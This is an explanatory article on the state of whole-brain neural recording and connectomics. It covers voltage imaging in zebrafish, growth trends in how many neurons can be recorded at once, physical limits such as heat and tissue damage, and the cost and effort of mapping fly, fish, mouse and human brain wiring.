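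Researchers have filmed the fly's whole brain faster than that summary suggests, but filming the whole brain quickly does not guarantee that they can tell neurons apart. *NOSA, an Analytical Toolbox for Multicellular Optical Electrophysiology* describes recording voltage across a fly brain 200 times a second with a light-field microscope, which captures a volume in one snapshot from which a computer reconstructs the depths. Wang and colleagues explain that when such a snapshot covers a volume 200 micrometres deep, details smaller than about 3 micrometres blur together, making the resolution too coarse for densely packed cells.

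The phrase "whole brain" has no standard definition. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a strict one, under which a recording must capture more than 90 percent of the brain's neurons at the same time and distinguish each one. No recording from any animal had met this standard when they published in September 2025. Recordings from zebrafish larvae came closest, at about 80 percent.

The threshold is a convention, and the result depends on what counts as the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the worm about 50 percent because they count its whole nervous system. But they describe the dense region in its head as its brain, and that region contains roughly half of the worm's neurons, so 150 head neurons would be most of it. The zebrafish figure has a similar weakness because it describes coverage of the brain, and a microscope can cover a region without separating every neuron in it.

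### Filming voltage directly

A voltage indicator avoids the delay of calcium imaging. It is a protein in the cell membrane whose brightness follows the voltage across that membrane, so it shows spikes as they happen. It also shows voltage changes too small to trigger a spike, which a probe outside the cell does not detect.

The signal is faint, however. Wang and colleagues report that their voltage indicator changes brightness by about 10 percent, whereas calcium indicators often change by more than 50 percent. Each frame also collects little light because the exposure has to be short. Photons arrive at random, so if an average of N photons from a neuron reach the camera in each frame, the count fluctuates by about √N, or 1/√N of the total. With 10,000 photons, this noise is 1 percent. If the camera runs four times as fast under the same light, only 2,500 photons arrive per frame and the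 noise doubles to 2 percent. Stronger light restores the photon count but bleaches the indicator sooner.

For these reasons, early experiments in zebrafish were small. Böhm and colleagues describe one from 2019 that recorded about a dozen neurons in the midbrain and one from 2024 that filmed more than 100 neurons in the spinal cord at 500 frames a second.

Wang and colleagues filmed most of a larva's brain 200.8 times a second. A microscope lens is too heavy to move up and down that fast, so they formed a second image of the brain elsewhere in the instrument and scanned through it with a mirror that weighs about a hundredth of a gram. Each scan has 30 planes, so two cameras working side by side have to record about 6,000 images a second.

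They could make out single neurons in about 85 percent of the imaged brain. The rest was either shadowed by the eyes or too blurred. They recorded a much smaller share of the neurons. Some cells did not make the indicator, and blood cells drifting through the light sheet cast flickering stripes that can look like spikes. After the team discarded the cells affected by the stripes, between 12,935 and 19,039 neurons remained in each of four fish. Böhm and colleagues' review, which Wang co-wrote, gives a figure of more than 25,000, but that matches the count before those cells were discarded.

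Wang and colleagues describe their yield as about a quarter of the brain's neurons. With the estimate they use, 78,000 neurons per larva, the yield was about a quarter in the best fish and 17 to 21 percent in the other three. If a larva has 140,000 neurons, as in Janelia's draft wiring map, the yield in the best fish falls to 14 percent.

The recording misses many spikes even in the neurons it covers. The indicator reacts and recovers in under a millisecond, but the microscope returns to each neuron only every 5 milliseconds. To measure the loss, the team filmed a single plane 1,000 times a second and then kept only every fifth frame, which removed 30 percent of the spikes. A slower indicator would help, because its glow would last until the next frame. In a simulation with one such protein, ASAP5-Kv, 99.7 percent of the spikes remained.

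Most recordings lasted about 35 seconds. The longest ran for 200 seconds, and in a separate test the indicator lost half its brightness after about 210 seconds. The light was about 33 times as strong as in whole-brain calcium imaging, but the team found no sign of damage when they stained the tissue afterwards.

Even such short films captured activity that calcium imaging would have blurred. When Wang and colleagues shone ultraviolet light at a fish, neurons in the optic tectum, a visual centre, fired in a sequence lasting about 200 milliseconds, which is shorter than the interval between two frames of a conventional whole-brain calcium film. Neurons near the outer edge fired first, on both sides of the brain in three fish and on one side in the fourth.

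This work, published in August 2026, improves speed but falls far short of the 90 percent criterion. In March 2026, Böhm and colleagues described recording spikes from an entire brain as "within reach", which implies that nobody had done it yet.

### Coverage, speed, duration and movement

| Recording | Neurons at once | Share of the animal's neurons | Volumes per second | Length | State of the animal |
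|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium (Atanas and colleagues) | about 150 | about 50% | 1.7 | 16 minutes | Crawling freely |
| Zebrafish larva, voltage (Wang and colleagues) | 12,935 to 19,039 | 17 to 24% of 78,000 | 200.8 | Mostly 35 seconds | Awake but paralysed |
| Mouse, calcium (Demas and colleagues) | 1,065,289 | 1.5 to 2.1% | 2.2 | 9 minutes | Awake under a fixed microscope |

A microscope can take only so many measurements a second, so recording more neurons means measuring each one less often. Demas and colleagues measured about a million neurons 2.2 times a second, for a total of 2.3 million readings a second. In their best fish, Wang and colleagues took about 3.8 million readings a second from about 19,000 neurons, or about 200 per neuron. Which approach is better depends on the question. The slower recordings can show which areas of the cortex take part in a behaviour, but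 they cannot show the order in which neurons fire within a tenth of a second.

Recording time is also limited, because light bleaches the indicator and can harm the cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers can film the same worm in sessions of 5 to 15 minutes over several days, for a few hours in all, without seriously harming it. A worm lives for about two weeks, so a single 16-minute session covers less than 0.1 percent of its life. An animal does much of its learning outside such a session. Researchers can follow neurons for longer with probes, and have tracked some of the same neurons in mice for weeks.

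Movement spoils images, so most large recordings hold the animal still. Wang and colleagues paralysed their fish because tail twitches distorted the voltage traces beyond repair. A paralysed fish can still try to swim. In the 2019 experiment that Böhm and colleagues describe, electrodes on the tail picked up the spinal cord's signals to the muscles, and a computer moved the scenery under the fish as if it were swimming. *Microfluidics-Enabled Simultaneous Imaging of Neural Activity and Behavior* presents a device that grips the head of a *C. elegans* worm and leaves the tail free, which gives clearer images of the neurons while a second camera films the behaviour. These methods let researchers study some behaviour, but they don't show how the brain works when the animal feeds, flees or meets others of its kind.

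### Chemical signals that the microscope misses

Calcium and voltage indicators show electrical activity. Neurons also influence each other with neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that spread beyond a single synapse and change how groups of cells respond. Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, often work similarly. Two brains with the same electrical activity at one moment could behave differently a minute later because their chemistry differs.

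Researchers have built fluorescent indicators for some of these substances. Böhm and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Kawashima, Wei and colleagues imaged serotonin neurons in zebrafish that were learning how hard to swim. Voltage imaging showed that the neurons fell silent when the fish began to swim and then rebounded if the fish saw that it was moving forward. Indicators for the transmitters GABA and glutamate showed that this happened because an inhibitory signal arrived first, followed by an excitatory one. Another indicator measured the serotonin that the neurons released. The team needed a different indicator for each chemical and studied one small group of cells.

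Zanichelli and colleagues write that existing indicators cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals known in the animals they survey. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched peptides to receptors in 461 pairs, in which a peptide or receptor may have several partners. The peptides' effects last from seconds to hours, and experiments that trace how activity spreads from one worm neuron to the others suggest that peptides also carry some of the fast signals. Imaging all 302 of the worm's neurons would record the electrical effects of these peptides without showing which peptides caused them.

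## How fast the number of recorded neurons is growing

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown exponentially since the 1950s. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that it had doubled about every 7.4 years for five decades. They compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Later estimates of the doubling time for electrode recordings range from 3.6 to 6 years. At 3.6 years instead of 7.4, the trend would reach all the neurons in a mouse brain about half a century sooner.

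### The forecast of 2011

Stevenson and Kording collected 56 studies, according to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. They plotted the largest recordings of each period on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The formula is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T),

where N₀ is the number of neurons at the start, t is the number of years since then and T is the doubling time. The best fit was T = 7.4 years, give or take 0.4, or growth of about 10 percent a year. That is slow by the standards of other technologies. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, set it beside computers, which doubled in speed every two years, and DNA sequencing, which improved faster still. Over 15 years, doubling every two years gives a 180-fold increase, and doubling every 7.4 years gives a fourfold one.

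In 2011, Stevenson and Kording forecast that physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once by 2026. That would be a fourfold increase, which implies a starting point of about 250 neurons. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) gave the same figure for the electrode arrays of the time.

For electrodes, the forecast was almost exactly right. Chang and colleagues' Quad Base recordings of 2026 averaged 1,139 units. Flexible probes had already recorded slightly more. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) lists one recording of 1,355 units and another study that averaged 1,401. Stevenson still keeps the dataset on his lab's public page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, and asks other researchers for results he has missed. The page still gives the doubling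 time as about seven years, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reported on his blog xcorr in 2021 that Stevenson had lowered his estimate to six. At that pace, 250 neurons become about 1,400 in 15 years, which matches the flexible probes.

Imaging has increased the number of recorded neurons much faster than a doubling every 7.4 years. At that rate, starting from 250 neurons in 2011, recordings would reach one million neurons around 2100. Demas and colleagues recorded that many in mouse cortex in 2021, though they sampled each neuron only about twice a second.

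All these counts depend on how researchers define a recorded neuron. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) cautions that "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things as methods diversified. In the brain-wide map of the mouse, strict quality checks cut the count about eightfold. An eightfold difference is three doublings, so a change in the counting rule can be mistaken for 22 years of progress.

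### Why the later estimates are shorter

Mineault refitted the electrode recordings compiled by Urai and colleagues with a different kind of regression and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. A curve that allows growth to speed up gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience might help make AI safe, added papers found with the help of a language model and fitted only recordings made after 1990.

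| Estimate | Recordings | Method | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording (2011) | Electrodes, since the 1950s | Straight line through the logarithms | 7.4 years |
| Stevenson's update (by 2021) | Electrodes | Updated estimate | 6 years |
| Mineault (2021) | Electrodes | Poisson regression | 4.5 years |
| Mineault (2021) | Electrodes | Accelerating curve | 3.6 years at present |
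| Stevenson's reanalysis (2021) | Electrodes | Several models | 4.5 to 5.6 years |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) | Electrodes, after 1990 | Straight line through the logarithms | 5.2 years |
| Mineault (2021) | Imaging | Negative binomial regression | A little under 2 years |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) | Imaging, after 1990 | Straight line through the logarithms | 1.6 years |

Much of the spread comes from how heavily each method weights the recent, large recordings. A straight line fitted to the logarithms gives every study equal weight, so a study that recorded two neurons in 1960 influences the slope as much as one that recorded hundreds in 2017. Poisson regression uses the counts themselves and assumes that a count of N varies by about √N, which is about 32 percent for a study with 10 neurons but only 3 percent for one with 1,000. The larger study therefore has about 100 times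 as much weight in the fit.

For example, suppose four studies, 20 years apart, record 1, 4, 32 and 1,024 neurons. Growth is speeding up, with two doublings in the first interval, three in the second and five in the third. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms gives a doubling time of 6.1 years. Poisson regression gives 4.3 years, close to the 4.0 years of the last interval. It predicts 1,020 neurons for the last study, close to the actual 1,024, but only 0.06 for the first, which recorded 1. Mineault also found that his Poisson line fitted the early decades of the real data poorly.

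That misfit led him to the accelerating curve, in which the doubling time shrinks over time. It fitted visibly better, and he gives its current doubling time a 95 percent interval of 3.5 to 3.7 years. The interval is narrow because it assumes the model is right. Stevenson's reanalysis used much the same history and found no doubling time below 4.5 years, so uncertainty about the model makes the current doubling time much less certain than the interval suggests.

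Dropping the early decades has a similar effect to using Poisson regression. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* fitted the same kind of straight line as Stevenson and Kording, but started in 1990 and got a doubling time of 5.2 years. Together, the fits are good evidence that electrode recordings have recently grown faster than their average rate since the 1950s, but they don't establish that growth will keep accelerating. The newer estimates also depend heavily on one family of devices, because nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in the 2024 dataset used Neuropixels probes with several shanks.

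The imaging estimates are less reliable. Mineault had to set one parameter by hand to get his model to work, and he warned that new data could change the result wildly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that neuron counts don't reflect signal quality, which varies widely between imaging methods.

### How long until a whole mouse brain

Going from a recording of 10,000 neurons to one of all 70 million in a mouse's brain would require a 7,000-fold increase, or 12.8 doublings. That would take about 95 years at 7.4 years per doubling, 66 years at 5.2 and 46 years at 3.6. The 70 million figure is the older of two estimates. The newer one, 50 million, requires about half a doubling less, which shortens the longest of these times by only four years.

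Starting from 10,000 neurons is generous for electrodes, because *NeuroAI for AI Safety* expects electrode recordings of that size to become commonplace only in 2035. Starting from the 1,139 units of the Quad Base experiments, the wait is 118 years at the slowest rate and 57 at the fastest. On Mineault's more optimistic, accelerating curve, a typical electrode recording would reach one million neurons by 2045. From about 1,000 neurons in 2021, that would take ten doublings in 24 years, or one every 2.4 years, which is much faster than the rate he measured. He notes that the projection ignores any upper limit.

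In 2021, Urai and colleagues extrapolated that recordings of every neuron in a mouse brain might arrive "between two decades and a century from now". The original trend gives 95 years, close to the upper end of that range. To get from 10,000 neurons to a whole mouse brain in two decades, the number of recorded neurons would have to double every 1.6 years, the rate that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* later estimated for imaging.

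The record for imaging has hardly moved since 2021, when it was about a million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues still put the limit in mice at about one million in September 2025, when a doubling time of 1.6 years would have produced nearly six million. At that rate, going from one million neurons to 70 million would take 6.1 doublings, or about ten years, but the trend line describes typical large studies, and the million-neuron recording was far above it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* forecasts imaging of 10 million neurons in 2035. Extrapolating from that forecast at 1.6 years per doubling gives only about 23,000 neurons in 2021 and 70 million around 2040, which is close to the near end of Urai and colleagues' range.

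Recording every neuron in a human brain is much further off. Going from 10,000 neurons to 86 billion requires 23 doublings, which would take 170 years at the original rate and 83 years at Mineault's fastest.

Researchers may not need to record every neuron, however. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimated how many independent patterns of activity existing recordings contain. It found about 30 in the worm and hundreds in the zebrafish larva, and its extrapolations for the mouse ranged from about 10,000 to about a million. Each figure is far below the animal's number of neurons, so a well-chosen sample might capture most of what the whole population does. How large a sample the mouse would require is uncertain, because the extrapolations vary a hundredfold. The estimates may also be too low, because the recordings covered few behaviours and an animal that does little produces fewer patterns.

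Larger samples also bring diminishing returns. Stevenson and Kording tested how well a model could predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of the others. In recordings from motor and visual cortex, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, as Musacchio describes. Going from 100 to 200 neurons therefore helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 would. If that relation holds, exponential growth in the number of recorded neurons produces only linear improvement in prediction. Stevenson and Kording expected this improvement to level off once a recording includes most of the cells that drive the neuron being predicted.

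### Counting measurements instead of neurons

A count of neurons treats a film with two frames a second as equal to a recording that catches every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues use a measure that takes speed into account, which they call the instantaneous information rate:

information rate = number of neurons × measurements of each neuron per second, up to 200.

Electrodes sample the voltage 30,000 times a second, but mostly to tell one cell's spikes from another's, so the cap limits the count to 200 measurements a second per neuron. Filming one million neurons twice a second gives 2 million measurements a second. An electrode recording of 5,000 neurons, at the full 200 a second, would give 1 million, which is half the information rate from 1/200 as many neurons.

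By this measure, recording a whole mouse brain is much further away. The ceiling is 70 million neurons times 200 measurements a second each, or 14 billion measurements a second. A film of a million neurons covers 1.4 percent of the neurons but reaches only 0.014 percent of that ceiling. Closing the gap would take a 7,000-fold increase instead of a 70-fold one, or 12.8 doublings instead of 6.1. If imaging also doubled every 1.6 years on this measure, that would take about twenty years instead of ten.

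The recordings also rank differently by this measure. A calcium recording that covers 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain once a second reaches 0.4 percent of that brain's ceiling. Wang and colleagues' best voltage recording measured each recorded neuron at the full 200 times a second, so its share of the ceiling equals the share of neurons it recorded, 14 to 24 percent.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the information rate of the leading recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. A hundredfold rise in 17 years is one doubling every 2.6 years. Going from today's film of a million neurons to a recording of a whole mouse brain requires 12.8 more doublings, which would take about 33 years at that pace.

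The measure captures slightly less than its name suggests, because it counts measurements regardless of how much each one reveals. A noisy reading from a dim cell counts as much as a clear spike. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the measure also ignores how long the recording lasts.

### What physics allows

All these dates depend on the growth continuing. Marblestone and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, examined what could stop it. They asked what it would take to record 1,000 times a second from all of a mouse's neurons, which they put at 75 million. Microscopes are limited first by light scattering and then by heat. For electrodes, the tightest limit in practice is the tissue damage caused by inserting them. Getting the data out is a smaller problem as long as a cable can carry them.

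Scattering already limits how deep a microscope can see into the brain. Marblestone and colleagues put the limit at 1 to 2 millimetres even at favourable infrared wavelengths, and a faster laser or camera cannot change that. To see deeper, they suggest indicators that work entirely in the infrared, methods that measure the scattering and correct for it, and tiny light sources and detectors placed inside the brain. The implanted devices would bring back the problem of displacing tissue.

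Heat limits the speed of the recording. Marblestone and colleagues assume that brain tissue can warm by about 2°C for hours without severe damage. Blood carries heat away, and they calculate that a mouse brain can get rid of about 40 milliwatts within that limit. Two-photon microscopy needs at least one laser pulse per neuron per frame. With about 100 million neurons, 1,000 frames a second and a tenth of a billionth of a joule per pulse, the power is

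10⁸ × 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10 watts,

or 250 times the limit. The same arithmetic allows about four frames a second. A slow calcium film of the whole brain could therefore stay within the heat limit if the light could reach every cell, but a film fast enough to time spikes could not. The 40 milliwatts is probably an underestimate, because the calculation leaves out some of the ways in which the brain cools. Very short recordings could also use more power, since the tissue takes two or three minutes to warm up. Brighter indicators would help too, and Marblestone and colleagues estimate that some could bring the power down to around 100 milliwatts.

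Light scattering doesn't affect electrodes, but they have to sit close to the neurons they record. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that an electrode can detect a spike up to about 130 micrometres away, so 130,000 electrodes could in principle detect spikes from every neuron in a mouse brain. However, each electrode would pick up about 800 cells, and its voltage trace cannot carry enough information to separate them all. If software could sort 100 neurons per electrode, which is about the theoretical limit, recording the whole brain would require 750,000 electrodes. At 10 neurons per electrode, an optimistic figure for the software of 2013, it would require 7.5 million.

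Every electrode also needs a wire to the surface. Marblestone and colleagues assume that the implant may displace no more than 1 percent of the brain's volume, a threshold they call a first guess. To stay within it, 7.5 million wires with an average length of 4 millimetres would have to be about 0.4 micrometres thick. Manufacturers can make structures that fine, so the paper concludes that volume alone is unlikely to rule out electrical recording of the whole brain.

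Kaszás and colleagues are less hopeful, because the wires also have to get into the brain. They assume that each electrode can separate the signals of only three neurons, in line with recent experiments. Recording every neuron in one cubic millimetre of cortex would then take 30,667 electrodes on 608 shanks, each at most 4.6 micrometres thick, which is much thinner than a Neuropixels shank. Very thin shanks tend to buckle as they enter the tissue. The force a shank can withstand is proportional to the fourth power of its thickness, so halving the thickness reduces that force to a sixteenth.

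To compare the damage done by recording devices, Kaszás and colleagues use the "butcher number", the number of neurons a device destroys divided by the number it records. They want it below 0.05. Their estimate for a Neuropixels recording in animals is 4.6, with 927 neurons destroyed and 200 recorded. For the grids and microwires implanted in patients, it is mostly between 190 and 290. The lowest on their list is 1.5, for a flexible probe. If researchers added more probes at that ratio, they could record at most 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 percent, of the neurons before they had destroyed the rest. At the Neuropixels ratio, the maximum is 18 percent. These figures are rough because the numbers of destroyed neurons are estimated from probe size and average neuron density.

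*Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron* (2019) comes to the opposite conclusion. It argues, from calculations of material strength, signal strength and heat, that engineers should be able to build rigid electrodes that record essentially every neuron in the cortex, using existing materials that probe makers do not usually choose. Kaszás and colleagues instead look at what probes have achieved so far. A future probe could therefore prove the 2019 argument right, but no device in the 2025 review comes close to recording every neuron.

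The data rate is easier to handle. One bit per neuron per millisecond adds up to 75 billion bits a second, which Marblestone and colleagues round up to 100 billion. Optical fibres can carry all of that uncompressed. Software could also compress the data, because most neurons are silent in most milliseconds. A neuron that fires five times a second produces about 45 bits of information a second instead of 1,000. Wireless implants can't carry the full rate, because sending that much data by radio would take more power than the brain can tolerate. Implanted electronics would also have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient to record every neuron without overheating the tissue.

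Kording proposed recording neural activity in DNA, without wires or light. An enzyme inside each neuron would copy a known strand of DNA and make more mistakes when the cell was active. Researchers would later sequence the copies and infer from the errors when the cell had been active. Marblestone and colleagues found that such a "molecular ticker tape" appears to be physically possible, but as of 2013 nobody had demonstrated one in neurons. They also noted that timing events to within about a millisecond would require synchronizing the copies across millions of cells or time-stamping them.

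## How a wiring diagram of a brain is made

Heat, scattered light and tissue damage limit how many neurons researchers can record, because the animal has to stay alive. Connectomics uses dead tissue, which researchers can slice and image for as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think a wiring diagram of a whole mammalian brain is feasible in principle, but they expect recording every neuron in such a brain to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. The main obstacle to a wiring diagram is labour, because people still have to find and fix the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons through the images.

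### From tissue to images

The first step is fixation, in which researchers pump chemicals through the dying animal's brain to hold the cells in place. They then remove the brain and stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope.

Light microscopes are too coarse for this work because they blur together points less than about 250 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers usually aim for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. These are still too coarse for gap junctions, the direct electrical contacts between some neurons, which are about 2 nanometres across, so many connectomes record them incompletely.

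An electron microscope images only a thin layer at a time. Many teams cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one. Others image the surface of a solid block, remove 5 to 20 nanometres with an ion beam and image the fresh surface. The ion beam gives finer detail in depth, but it destroys the tissue, so nobody can image it again.

The fastest microscopes scan with 91 electron beams at once. Each machine can cost up to $10 million, plus about as much again for three to five years of maintenance. In short bursts it captures 3.6 billion voxels a second, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. Twenty microscopes, each averaging 200 million voxels a second, would need

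5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (20 × 2 × 10⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years.

Software then aligns the images. Sections stretch and tear, so the program warps each image to fit its neighbours. A shift of 50 nanometres can put one axon where another should be and make the tracing software follow the wrong cell. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best methods now misalign as few as 0.06 percent of image pairs.

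### Split errors and merge errors

Tracing, or segmentation, means deciding which voxels belong to the same cell. Developers train a neural network to do this using examples labelled by hand. One common type, the flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a cell and spreads outward until it reaches the membrane. Another network finds synapses, which appear as dark patches of membrane with small packets of transmitter on the sending side. For each synapse, the software identifies the traced cell on each side and adds a connection from sender to receiver. Researchers often use the number of synapses between two cells as a rough measure of the connection's strength.

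Even rare mistakes matter because neurons are so long. A millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software loses its way in one image out of every 50,000, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of following that millimetre correctly is

(1 − 1/50,000)^50,000 ≈ 37 percent.

To follow 99 percent of such axons correctly, it could make only one mistake in about five million images.

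A split error breaks one neuron into pieces. A detached piece of axon still has its synapses, but the map no longer shows which cell they belong to. A merge error joins parts of different neurons into one object. This usually does more harm because it adds false routes between cells, while a split only removes real ones. Suppose neurons A and B each receive signals from 1,000 cells and send signals to 1,000 others, with no partners in common. A correct map contains one million two-step routes through A and another million through B. If the software merges A and B, the combined cell has 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, giving four million routes, half of which do not exist in the brain.

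A single merge can distort an analysis of the whole brain if it joins two neurons that carry signals between distant regions. Merges also build on each other, because if the software joins neuron A to B and B to C, all three become one object. If merges were spread at random, a giant object would begin to form once there were half as many merges as neurons, or 50,000 merges in a volume of 100,000 neurons. Real merges cluster where the images are poor, so this threshold is only a guide. It still helps explain why developers often set their software to split a cell in uncertain cases.

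Proofreaders correct these errors on a screen. A neuron with two cell bodies is almost certainly a merge, and an axon that stops abruptly in the middle of the tissue is probably a split. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. Zanichelli and colleagues also give 40 hours, but only for the local branches of one axon, in one of the hardest types of cortical cell to trace.

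### Worm, fly, fish and human maps

Sydney Brenner, John White and colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986, after about 15 years of work at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. They had hoped to trace the neurons by computer. Gerry Rubin, then a student there, recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that they took about two years to realise that computers were not nearly powerful enough; theirs had 64 kilobytes of memory. They instead printed the images and traced the cells with coloured pens. The finished map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions.

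The map is a composite, so no single worm had exactly this wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues list its sources as three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, although elsewhere they give the number of animals as eight. Brenner's team relied on worms being wired almost identically. Researchers have since mapped about ten worms individually and found that this is only partly true. Much the same neurons touch each other in every worm, but as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ even between two hermaphrodites of the same age.

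In 2024, the FlyWire Consortium, led from Princeton, published the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain. The brain came from a female and had about 140,000 neurons. The map left out the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. In June 2026, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a map of a female's brain and nerve cord together. The fly's nervous system has about 160,000 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*.

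On 3 September 2026, Janelia, Google and their partners published a wiring diagram of the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly, which they had released as a preprint the year before. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) lists among the partners a group at the laboratory, where Brenner's team had traced the worm's nervous system.

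The male fly's wiring diagram took about four years to make. The researchers cut the tissue into blocks before imaging it, and the blocks no longer fitted together perfectly. According to International Business Times Australia, Michał Januszewski of Google told Ars Technica that a generative model filled the gaps so that the tissue looked continuous. The filled-in tissue is a guess, so the accuracy of a neuron's tracing across a seam depends on that guess being right. A second model traced the cells, and the software found over 300 million synapses. Human proofreaders corrected the results, and the team used their corrections to improve the software.

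The New Indian Express article *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports 289 neurons found only in males, 71 found only in females and 138 found in both sexes but with different shapes and wiring. These are probably counts of cell types, because most fly neurons come in left–right pairs and two of the three numbers are odd. With so few complete brains to compare, it is also hard to tell how much flies of the same sex vary.

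Several teams have imaged whole brains of zebrafish larvae in enough detail to see synapses, but proofreading is unfinished. Svara and colleagues published images of a five-day-old larva in 2022. By September 2025, software had traced its cells and found its synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues expected manual correction to take a few more years. Volunteers and researchers are also still correcting Fish1, the Harvard and Google dataset. A third project, by Harvard, Janelia and Google Research, recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish and then imaged the same brain. Schons expected its connectome in 2026, but in September Live Science still described the zebrafish larva as a near-term goal.

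The largest human sample is much further from completion. In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of a slab of temporal cortex, 170 micrometres thick, that surgeons had removed during epilepsy surgery. Its volume is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a human brain, and the images fill 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. When Zanichelli and colleagues assessed the map in 2025, people had fully proofread 104 of the neurons, or 0.65 percent. Expert reviewers needed over 3.5 hours per neuron, so the rest would take one person at least 55,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. Even then, many axons would end at the edge of the slab.

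| Map | Neurons | State |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) | 302 | Complete, but a composite of several animals |
| Female fly, brain (2024) | about 140,000 | Complete |
| Female fly, brain and nerve cord (June 2026) | about 160,000 | Complete |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord (September 2026) | over 166,000 | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva, whole brain | about 100,000 to 140,000 | Imaged several times, proofreading unfinished |
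| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ (2024) | about 16,000 | 104 neurons proofread by 2025 |

### What a mouse brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. These figures cover the whole process, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. The zebrafish figure is provisional because the proofreading is unfinished, but it fits with Schons's report that the combined recording and wiring project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, or more than $100 for each of 100,000 neurons.

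At the zebrafish price, a mouse brain would cost

70 million neurons × $100 = $7 billion.

A budget of $1 billion would allow about $14 per neuron. With the newer count of 50 million neurons, it would allow $20, and the total cost at $100 per neuron would fall to $5 billion. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold between 1986 and 2025, halving about every five years. At that pace, it would take about 15 years to fall from $100 to $14. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, projects a fall to about $1 by 2030. The cost would have to halve every nine months to fall that far from $100 in 2025.

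The starting cost for a mouse is probably higher than $100 per neuron, because mouse neurons take so much longer to proofread. Forty hours of work at $10 an hour comes to $400 per neuron, and Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000. For 70 million neurons, the total would be $28 billion at the first rate and $70 billion at the second. Schons reports that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated lower costs in 2023, of $7 to $21 billion for proofreading, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and $200 to $300 million for imaging. To reach $14 per neuron, the cost would therefore have to fall 7-fold to about 70-fold, with almost all of the savings coming from proofreading.

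Storage is expensive too, but less of an obstacle. At 10-nanometre resolution and two bytes per voxel, the images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Wellcome's figure of 500 petabytes is what one byte per voxel would give. Voxels of 25 nanometres would need only 64 petabytes, but the thinnest axons would then be two voxels wide. Compression looks more promising. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that shrinks the images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce an exabyte to about 8 petabytes. A human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes uncompressed, more than a tenth of the digital storage they estimate the world had in 2025.

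### Ways to make tracing cheaper

The most direct way to save money is to automate proofreading. Google Research released a system for this, PATHFINDER, in May 2025. It generates many possible ways of joining the fragments into neurons. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people have checked, scores each candidate by whether its branches, curves and proportions look like those of a real neuron. The system can then reject many false merges that a human would otherwise have to find.

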